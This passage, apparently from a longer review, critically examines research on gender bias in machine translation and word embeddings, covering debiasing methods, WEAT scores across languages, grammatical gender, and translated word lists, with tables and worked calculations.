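Their test sentences had the form "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a refrigeration mechanic", with about a thousand occupations. "Friend" should become *amiga* for a woman and *amigo* for a man. In other versions, the name "Mary" or "John" replaced the pronoun. All the systems got at least 99.9 percent of the men right, but results for women varied widely:

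| Starting embeddings | Used in | *Amiga* after "her" (%) | *Amiga* after "Mary" (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8 | 69.5 | 29.78 |
| GloVe | Encoder | 2.6 | 0.0 | 30.21 |
| GloVe | Decoder | 95.0 | 4.0 | 30.24 |
| GloVe | Both | 100.0 | 90.0 | 30.62 |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Encoder | 100.0 | 99.5 | 30.16 |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Decoder | 12.0 | 0.0 | 30.09 |
| Hard-Debiased GloVe | Both | 99.9 | 100.0 | 29.95 |
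| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0 | 7.7 | 29.12 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2 | 51.8 | 30.13 |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6 | 56.4 | 30.74 |

Escudé Font and Costa-jussà report that BLEU rose by up to one point, from 29.78 to 30.74, when both the encoder and the decoder used GN-GloVe. Ordinary GloVe, which keeps its gender associations, reached 30.62. Only 0.12 of the 0.96 points came with the removal of gender, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gain probably came from starting with good word vectors. The system with the best BLEU score also did worse than the baseline on "Mary".

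The results for *amiga* do not follow the amount of gender in the embeddings either. With ordinary GloVe in the encoder alone, the system produced *amiga* after "her" in 2.6 percent of sentences. Adding ordinary GloVe to the decoder raised this to 100 percent, even though it meant using more biased embeddings. Hard-Debiased GloVe did very well in the encoder and very badly in the decoder. Because all the sentences share one template, a small change in a model can flip nearly every answer at once, so the thousand sentences are not independent tests. The swings may reflect chance differences between training runs as much as gender.

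When a system writes *amigo* for every Mary, nurses and mechanics alike, occupational stereotypes cannot explain it. The pattern reflects either a masculine default or a failure to recognise "Mary" as a gender cue. The scores for "friend" also do not measure how a system translates the occupation. For the refrigeration mechanic, seven of the ten systems correctly translated "friend" as *amiga* but called the same woman *mecánico*. Only the system with GN-GloVe on both sides wrote *mecánica*.

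It is also unclear how long the embeddings stayed debiased. The systems kept adjusting them during training on 16.6 million sentence pairs and could have relearned the gender associations.

### Three embedding tables and three methods

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* avoids that problem by changing the embeddings of a finished model. The researchers compared three methods of removing gender from OPUS-MT's embedding tables, changing one table at a time and keeping everything else the same.

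Hard-Debiasing, which comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on word embeddings, finds a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he". If *g* is that direction, with length 1, the method replaces an occupation's vector *v* with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$$

so that the new vector has no component along *g*. Gender can survive in other directions, though, and a classifier may still find it. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeats the process. LEACE calculates the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect gender at all.

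The test used only the 1,584 WinoMT sentences that contradict a stereotype. The original model got 48.1 percent of them right, averaged over German, Hebrew and Russian. After debiasing, the averages were:

| Table changed | Hard-Debiasing (%) | INLP (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

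Debiasing the encoder's input table is the most direct test of whether biased embeddings of English occupations cause gender errors. It removes only the general association between "mechanic" and men and leaves "she" unchanged. If that association caused many of the errors, removing it should have raised accuracy a lot. Hard-Debiasing raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and the two more thorough methods lowered it by about 5 points. One possible reason is that the later layers had learned to work with the original vectors and could not use the altered ones properly.

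The researchers suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the end of the decoder because they are linear, while Hard-Debiasing is not. This explanation is doubtful because the main step in Hard-Debiasing, a subtraction, is also linear.

The gains in the decoder are also hard to interpret, because the test contains no stereotypical sentences. Debiasing the output table makes the vectors for a masculine noun and its feminine partner more alike, which could weaken the effect of "she" as well as that of the stereotype. A model that chose gender at random would get about half of these sentences right, which is more than OPUS-MT got right in Hebrew or Russian. To rule out gains from more random choices, one would need to know whether accuracy fell on stereotypical sentences. Staliūnaitė and colleagues' debiased model shows that this is a real risk, because it made the Ukrainian mechanic feminine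 even after "they".

Results also depended on which words the researchers changed. Debiasing every word piece in the vocabulary produced garbled translations. Debiasing only occupations that the tokenizer keeps whole worked slightly better than also including those it splits:

| Target language | Original (%) | All occupations (%) | Unsplit occupations only (%) | Share of occupations unsplit (%) |
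|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 57.7 | 60.9 | 61.9 | 83 |
| Hebrew | 45.6 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 65 |
| Russian | 41.0 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59 |

These are the best results for each language across all methods and tables. They show a gain of 4.2 points in German, although the text gives 3.7. They also conflict with the previous table, because the best results for the three languages average 50.5 percent, so LEACE should not be able to average the 53.8 percent listed there. The statistical tests cover Hard-Debiasing and INLP but not LEACE, which is a further reason to treat its large gains with caution.

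The researchers link the small effect in Russian to its complex word forms, which leave fewer occupations unsplit. But Hebrew gained 2.8 points with only slightly more unsplit occupations. Russian also lacks acceptable feminine forms for many occupations, and changing the embeddings cannot add them.

BLEU fell slightly with Hard-Debiasing and LEACE, and more with INLP. INLP probably removed information that the model needed for other purposes, so a drop in gender accuracy with INLP could be a side effect of general damage to the model.

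The researchers manually checked the Hebrew translations after Hard-Debiasing in the encoder, the setting that altered the most sentences. Only 184 of the 1,584 translations had changed. The changes corrected the occupation's gender in 32 percent of these and made a correct gender wrong in 3 percent. In the remaining 65 percent, the change did not affect that person's gender, though it sometimes affected the other person's. For instance, an auditor of unspecified gender went from masculine to feminine.

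Debiasing therefore corrected about 59 of the original model's roughly 860 errors on these sentences, or about 7 percent, and introduced 5 or 6 new ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from gender information that Hard-Debiasing left in the vectors, but the component it removed can account for only a small share of the original errors.

### Does embedding bias predict biased output?

Researchers call bias in a model's embeddings intrinsic and bias in its performance on a task extrinsic. Those who work on debiasing embeddings often assume that the two are correlated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this by making embeddings more or less biased, then using them to train systems for coreference resolution and hate speech detection. They compared WEAT scores with each system's difference in performance between groups. For coreference resolution, they found a moderate correlation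 between the two measures with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText embeddings. For hate speech detection, the correlations were absent, negative or limited to a few conditions.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures had covered different biases. The standard WEAT lists cover career and family, or science and the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, covers occupations. They therefore built a WEAT from WinoBias's own occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". Across 45 versions of each type of embedding, its scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.91 with the stereotype gap in coreference. With the standard lists, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11. For gender bias in hate speech detection, even matched words gave correlations of only −0.14 to 0.33.

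The contrast between the word lists comes partly from the design. Katô and Miyao altered bias using words based on the standard lists, then used those lists to measure it. The WinoBias occupations may therefore have barely moved in the embedding space, leaving little variation to correlate with anything.

The high correlations are still good evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers moved occupations towards "he" or "she" themselves, and the coreference systems became more or less stereotyped as a result. But the systems still had a stereotype gap of about 10 points when the embeddings' WEAT score was zero. A coreference system can also learn stereotypes from its own training text, so a gap of that size would not show that the embeddings are biased.

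Zhao and colleagues found the reverse case, in which a system with biased embeddings produced nearly unbiased output. Their coreference system, which used ELMo, scored 79.1 on the harder WinoBias sentences that match a gender stereotype and 49.5 on those that contradict one. They retrained the system on text with a gender-swapped copy of every sentence, without changing ELMo, and the gap fell from 29.6 points to 1.0. When they instead neutralised the embeddings, partly by averaging ELMo's vectors for the original and gender-swapped sentences, a gap of 11.1 points remained.

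The choice of test data can also create or hide a correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) examined models that guess a person's occupation from a biography, and measured how easily one could extract gender from the models' internal vectors. This measure explained 57 percent of the variation in one kind of extrinsic bias when the vectors came from the biographies, but 2.5 percent when they came from WinoBias sentences.

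Here, as in Basta and Costa-jussà's earlier work, gender information that can be extracted from the embeddings counts as bias. That makes sense when a model predicts occupations from biographies, since a person's gender should not affect the prediction. But a model translating "she" into Italian needs that information, so correlations found in classification tasks may not carry over to translation.

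Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, found that no method of debiasing embeddings, used alone, consistently changed extrinsic bias in text classification. Text generation may be different. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a causal analysis by Vig and colleagues (2020), in which the embedding layer had a stronger effect on gender bias in generated text than any other layer. Translation is also text generation, but the source sentence constrains the output much more than a prompt does in free writing.

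The Hebrew experiment gives a rough idea of how strongly a gender error in translation indicates biased embeddings. OPUS-MT got about 54.4 percent of the anti-stereotypical sentences wrong with the original encoder embeddings, and the manual check implies about 51 percent with debiased ones. By these estimates, an error is about 1.07 times as likely with biased embeddings as without them. Someone who thought biased and unbiased embeddings equally likely should, after seeing one such error, raise the probability of bias from 50 to just under 52 percent. With LEACE's much larger average gain in the decoder, it would rise to 53 percent.

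## Embedding tests built from translated words

Researchers also use translation to build embedding tests. For example, they can measure bias in Italian word embeddings by translating an English word list into Italian and calculating a WEAT score from the Italian vectors. A translation error then changes the measured bias even though the embeddings stay the same.

### How one word changes a score

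Google Translate translated a list of English words into Italian, and Mohammadi measured how similar each Italian word's vector was to the vectors for *lui* ("he") and *lei* ("she"). The vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling. Subtracting the published similarity to *lei* from the similarity to *lui* gives 0.090 for *architetto* (architect), 0.113 for *politico* (politician) and 0.103 for *venditori* (salespeople). For three medical jobs, the differences are 0.026 for *medico* (doctor), 0.030 for *chirurgo* (surgeon) and −0.205 for *infermiera* (nurse).

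A WEAT with the first three words as *X* and the medical jobs as *Y* has an effect size of 1.39, meaning that the non-medical jobs lean further towards men. Three kinds of translation problem would change it as follows:

| Word lists | Mean of *X* minus mean of *Y* | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| As translated | 0.152 | 1.39 |
| Feminine *architetta* instead of *architetto* | 0.085 | 0.74 |
| "Nurse" translated in a wrong sense | 0.083 | 1.93 |
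| "Nurse" missing, "salespeople" dropped to match | 0.074 | 1.95 |

The third row assumes that the wrong word leans neither way. The other rows use Mohammadi's figures.

Each problem roughly halves the difference between the two groups, but only the first lowers the effect size, *d*. WEAT divides the difference by the spread among all six words, and most of that spread comes from *infermiera*, which lies far from the other five. Without *infermiera*, the spread shrinks more than the difference does, so *d* goes up. The standard gender tests have eight words in each set, which makes a single error less serious, but a list can contain several errors.

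A translator can choose the wrong sense of a word even in a full sentence, but the risk is greater in word lists, which give no context. In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) found that Yandex's translation site used *die Tabelle*, a table of figures, when translating "the table is soft" into German. The correct word, *der Tisch*, is masculine, so the error changed the grammatical gender as well as the meaning.

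### WEAT in seven languages

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, machine-translated WEAT's word lists from English into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and native speakers corrected the results. Where a translation had to specify gender, as with German *Freund* and *Freundin* for "friend", they included both forms. They dropped four of the ten tests because most of the American names in them were missing from the other languages' embeddings.

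Three of the remaining tests concern gender. The first compares male and female names, which stayed in English, on career and family words. The other two compare maths or science words with arts words on male and female terms. These are the effect sizes for fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with asterisks for results that were not statistically significant:

| Language | Names: career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
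|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.10* |
| German | 1.59 | 0.46* | 0.05* |
| Croatian | 1.83 | 0.72* | 0.13* |
| Russian | 1.87 | 0.59* | 0.37* |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

Lauscher and Glavaš took the small German effects as a sign that German texts are less biased. Grammar is another possible explanation for the two tests with arts words. German *Tanz* ("dance") is masculine and Italian *danza* is feminine, so a correct translation can move an arts word towards men in one language and towards women in the other. Including both masculine and feminine forms doesn't help, because *Tanz* has only one. But grammar can't be the whole explanation, because German also had a smaller effect than English (1.36 against 1.67) on a test unrelated to gender, which measures how strongly flowers and insects are associated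 with pleasant and unpleasant words.

Although Turkish has no grammatical gender, its WEAT results for maths and science are in opposite directions. The translated word lists may partly explain this. WEAT's male and female terms include "he" and "she", which are both *o* in Turkish, so a literal translation puts the same word in both sets, and those pronouns contribute nothing to the score.

Differences between languages are also hard to interpret because the results depend so much on how the embeddings are made. In English, the science/arts effect was 1.30 with fastText and 0.39 with another method, CBOW, although both were trained on Wikipedia. That gap is about as large as many of the gaps between languages.

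Including both gender forms can lower the effect size, *d*, in tests whose target words are occupations. Suppose the words in *X* all lean 0.05 towards men and those in *Y* all lean 0.05 towards women, which gives the maximum *d* of 2. If each word instead has a masculine form that leans a further 0.10 towards men and a feminine form that leans a further 0.10 towards women, the difference between the groups is unchanged but *d* falls to 0.89. A language with two forms per occupation would therefore look less biased than English even if the stereotype were equally strong.

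### Human and machine translations

Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, extended six WEAT tests to 24 languages. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of the English words and added gendered forms, along with five more words per category that suited their language. To compare human and machine translation directly, Mukherjee and colleagues left out the five extra words and used the same gender in both versions.

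The human translations gave larger effects more often than the machine translations did. In Korean, they did so in all six tests, with both fastText and vectors from BERT, a language model that computes a word's vector from its context. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that machine translation alone may not be enough for measuring bias.

A correct translation could well produce a larger effect, because mistranslated words probably have little to do with science or the arts and so pull the average difference towards zero. But the worked example shows that an error can also raise *d* while the difference shrinks. Native speakers might also have chosen words that fit a category especially well, which would strengthen the association without correcting an error. The comparison uses absolute effect sizes, so a stronger association in the unexpected direction also counts as a larger effect.

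In German, the effect was smaller with human translation. The embeddings showed a significant gender bias with Google's translations, but not with lists that used human translations, gendered forms and added words. Mukherjee and colleagues give this as another reason to prefer human translation, so they treat both larger and smaller effects as support for it. However, the German lists changed in three ways at once, and including both gender forms could lower the effect size by itself.

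Human-translated lists are still the better choice, because a native speaker can recognise that *Tabelle* is the wrong translation of "table". This argument rests on the meaning of the words, and the effect size adds little to it. Showing which lists measure bias more accurately would require an outside standard, such as the labour statistics that Caliskan and colleagues compared with English embeddings. Mukherjee and colleagues call WEAT an inconsistent measure, since relatively few of their results were significant.

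### When soup leans female

Even a perfect translation leaves the problem of grammatical gender. Embeddings are built from neighbouring words, and in Italian those words change with the noun's gender. A journey can be the masculine *viaggio*, which occurs near *lungo* ("long"), or the feminine *gita*, which occurs near *lunga*. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, measured how far Italian nouns lean towards *lui* ("he") or *lei* ("she"). *Zuppa* ("soup", feminine) leaned 0.079 towards "she", and *secolo* ("century", masculine) leaned 0.073 towards "he". On the same measure in English, "nurse" leaned 0.10 towards "she". The comparison is rough because the two languages have separate vector spaces, but the Italian results reflect grammar rather than stereotypes about soup or centuries.

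McCurdy and Serbetçi compared the effect of grammatical gender with that of an ordinary stereotype. They trained embeddings on the same film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, so that the content would be similar in each language. The association of men with careers and women with family was significant in English (effect size 1.6) and Dutch (1.0), but not in German or Spanish. For everyday objects, the association of masculine nouns with men and feminine nouns with women had an effect size of 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2.

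They also split the career and family words by grammatical gender. The difference between career and family words disappeared among masculine nouns in both German and Spanish but remained among feminine nouns, with an effect size of 1.1 in German. So a WEAT score in these languages can depend heavily on how many words in each set are masculine.

The association between grammatical gender and men or women in the embeddings might reflect a real association in speakers' minds. The psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported that German and Spanish speakers associate objects with men or women according to the noun's grammatical gender, but a later study failed to replicate one of their experiments. McCurdy and Serbetçi favour a simpler explanation, that the association comes from gender endings in the text. It nearly vanished when they reduced every word in the subtitles to its dictionary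 form, which removes most of those endings.

Reducing words to dictionary forms removes more than grammatical gender, though. It also lowered the career and family bias in English, which has no grammatical gender. This is probably because the procedure turned "she" into "he", removing the pronoun distinction from which embeddings learn about women and men.

### Taking grammar out of the vectors

Gonen and colleagues left the nouns alone and changed only the words around them. To measure the effect of grammar, they used 529 pairs of nouns for things, such as "word" and "dictionary", and compared pairs that have the same gender in Italian or German with pairs that don't. English translations of the same pairs served as a baseline, because nouns of the same gender may also happen to be more similar in meaning. The figures are differences in average cosine similarity between the two kinds of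 pair:

| Language | Original | After changing the context | English baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.076 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

Putting the context words into the feminine before training the Italian embeddings removed 92 percent of the excess over English. In German, using dictionary forms for the context words removed all of it. The first attempts removed only 35 percent in Italian and 12 percent in German, partly because the software treated the masculine and feminine forms of some common articles as different words.

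They also tried Hard-Debiasing, which reduced every noun's lean towards *lui* or *lei* to zero but removed only 17 percent of the excess similarity. A WEAT score near zero after this kind of debiasing therefore doesn't show that grammatical gender has been removed from the vectors.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, instead looked for two separate directions in Spanish and French embeddings. They calculated a semantic direction from pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man"), and a grammatical direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. The second could predict a noun's grammatical gender with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389, so Zhou and colleagues subtracted the overlap:

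$$\vec d_s = \vec d_{PCA} - \langle \vec d_{PCA}, \vec d_g\rangle\,\vec d_g$$

Here *d_PCA* is the first semantic direction, *d_g* is the grammatical direction, and *d_s* is what remains of *d_PCA* after subtracting its overlap with *d_g*. Most Spanish nouns for things were close to zero on this corrected direction. But "woman" is feminine in both meaning and grammar, so some of the overlap reflects meaning. The cosine between *d_PCA* and *d_g* is 0.389, so the subtraction removes about 15 percent of *d_PCA*'s squared length, and the method provides no way to tell how much of that was only grammar.

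For occupations, Zhou and colleagues compared the masculine form *w_m* with the feminine form *w_f*:

$$b_w = \big|\,|s(\vec w_m,A,B)| - |s(\vec w_f,A,B)|\,\big|$$

A bias of zero means that *doctora* leans towards women as far as *doctor* leans towards men. The total difference was 3.69 across 58 Spanish occupations (about 0.06 each) and 2.34 across 23 French ones (about 0.10 each). Both totals were highly significant. In the plotted Spanish examples, the feminine forms lay further from neutral than the masculine ones.

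This measure allows for grammar, but it doesn't necessarily detect stereotypes. Because *abogado* can also mean a lawyer of either gender, the masculine default alone could make the feminine form lean further than the masculine form in every occupation, including nursing. The Spanish scores for individual occupations correlated with the English scores at 0.45, which is better evidence of stereotypes because the masculine default would not put the occupations in a similar order in both languages.

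The same kind of measure can give two languages similar bias scores that aren't comparable. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) used tools such as Google Translate to translate 257 pairs of English occupation words into Spanish, German and French. If an occupation had only one form, such as Spanish *fiscal* ("prosecutor"), they used it as both the masculine and the feminine. The bias score was 0.083 in English and 0.080 in Spanish. But for "doctor" in English, the score measures whether one word is closer to male or female terms, while in Spanish it mostly measures whether the masculine form is as close to male terms as the feminine form is to female terms. They also found that the Spanish score depended on the vector space. Aligning the Spanish embeddings with English ones, so that translations lay close together,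 raised the score to 0.089, while aligning them with German ones lowered it to 0.063.

*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about test sentences translated by humans. It says that comparing Hebrew, Italian and Spanish with English and Chinese "will not be fair", because the gender in the translations may not match.

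In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages Requires Disentangling Grammatical Gender Signals*, Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022) made the most direct attempt to repair WEAT by repeatedly removing the grammatical gender signal from embeddings in five languages. The association between nouns and their grammatical gender fell by an average effect size of 1.3 in French, German and Italian, but only 0.56 in Polish and Spanish. The association weakened for more than 90 percent of 10,000 nouns for things. WEAT results also moved closer to measurements of implicit bias among people in the countries concerned.

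That agreement with people provides an outside standard, which the comparison of human and machine lists lacked, although five languages are too few for a firm conclusion. The correction matters most where grammar and stereotype conflict. For example, *fuerza* ("strength") is feminine in Spanish, so its grammar can hide an association between strength and men. However, some of the study's word lists came from Google Translate, and removing grammatical gender can't fix a translation that has the wrong sense. The problem of grammatical gender has since led to work on language models, including *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026).

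### English words before and after Google Translate

Mohammadi's study combines a translated word list with a claim about the cause of bias in translation. The list's 333 English words come from pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated from embeddings. Mohammadi measured how similar each English word's vector was to the vectors for "she" and "he". The largest difference between the two similarities was 0.44 in English and 0.26 in Italian. More than 69 percent of the English words were closer to "she", but only 45 percent of the translations were closer to *lei*.

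Mohammadi concluded that translation changes the direction of bias but not its strength, and that most of the bias comes from the embeddings used to train translation systems. The study did not examine any such embeddings, since all its vectors came from fastText and Google Translate supplied only the Italian words. Its scores therefore measure how fastText represents Google Translate's output, not the vectors inside Google Translate.

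The fall in the largest difference may have little to do with translation either. "He" and "she" had a cosine similarity of 0.61 in English, while *lui* and *lei* had one of 0.85. The closer two vectors are, the less any third word can favour one over the other. For vectors of length 1, the difference can't exceed

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(\vec a,\vec b)}$$

where *a* and *b* are the two pronouns. That ceiling is 0.88 in English and 0.55 in Italian, 38 percent lower. The largest difference that Mohammadi measured was 41 percent lower. The weaker "bias" in Italian may therefore just reflect how close *lui* and *lei* are in fastText.

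Individual words also contradict the claim. In fastText's English vectors, "architect" and "surgeon" were both more similar to "she" than to "he" (0.211 versus 0.065 for "architect"). If Google Translate had followed those associations, it would have made both words feminine, but it used the masculine *architetto* and *chirurgo*. Two words can't settle the question, so a proper test would use the translator's own embeddings and check whether neutral English words that are more similar to "she" than to "he" become feminine more often than other neutral words.

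The result for *architetta* suggests that the choice of form matters more than Mohammadi's conclusion implies. *Architetto* was more similar to *lui* than to *lei*, while *architetta* was more similar to *lei* (0.49 against 0.38). Google Translate's tendency to use masculine forms could therefore produce much of the shift towards men after translation, regardless of any bias in the embeddings.

That preference is hard to measure with this list. Of 157 gender-neutral English words, 91 became masculine in Italian and 32 feminine. But the list also includes adjectives and nouns for things, such as "brilliant" and "briefcase". Italian nouns for things have a fixed gender, and dictionaries list Italian adjectives in the masculine. Mohammadi counted "beard" as a change from masculine to feminine because *barba* is a feminine noun, and "maternal" as a change from feminine to masculine because Google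 Translate wrote *materno*. Neither change is an error or evidence of how the system treats women and men.

### Traces of translation

Training embeddings on translated text creates a further problem. Translated text tends to use more standardised constructions than text originally written in the same language, and its word choices tend to follow the source language. Linguists call these features translationese. *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues, 2022) tested whether embeddings contain traces of it.

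One study used European Parliament speeches in English, German and Spanish, half of them originals and half translations. It trained a simple classifier to distinguish original from translated sentences using each sentence's vector. With vectors from four ready-made methods, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 64 to 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of that accuracy may come from differences in topic rather than from translation, since politicians from different countries talk about different things.

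The results for single words are higher, at 91 to 100 percent, but less convincing because of how the tests were designed. In one version, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues labelled every word by its origin, so that "house" in an original and "house" in a translation counted as different words. Words from originals then occurred only near other words from originals, so the two groups might have separated even if they had been made by randomly dividing a single set of originals. In the other version, the researchers used a direction in the embeddings to sort the words into two groups, then trained the classifier to recover those groups. The sentence results are better evidence because the ready-made models were not trained on any such labels.

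INLP, a method other researchers used to remove gender from translation models, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50 percent in every case, but traces of translation remained. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues translated English sentences into German and back, then trained a system to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on these texts was 58.4 percent before INLP and 60.1 percent after, compared with 65.6 percent for a system trained and tested on the original English.

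Their study did not measure gender, but Saunders and Byrne's attempt to balance a corpus automatically showed that translation can change the genders in a text. Embeddings trained on such translations would reflect the translator's masculine default, and a researcher using a WEAT might then attribute it to writers of the target language. Even McCurdy and Serbetçi's subtitles, which kept the content similar across languages, included translations. To separate the translator's influence from the writers', one could train embeddings on original and translated texts about the same topics and give both the same test.
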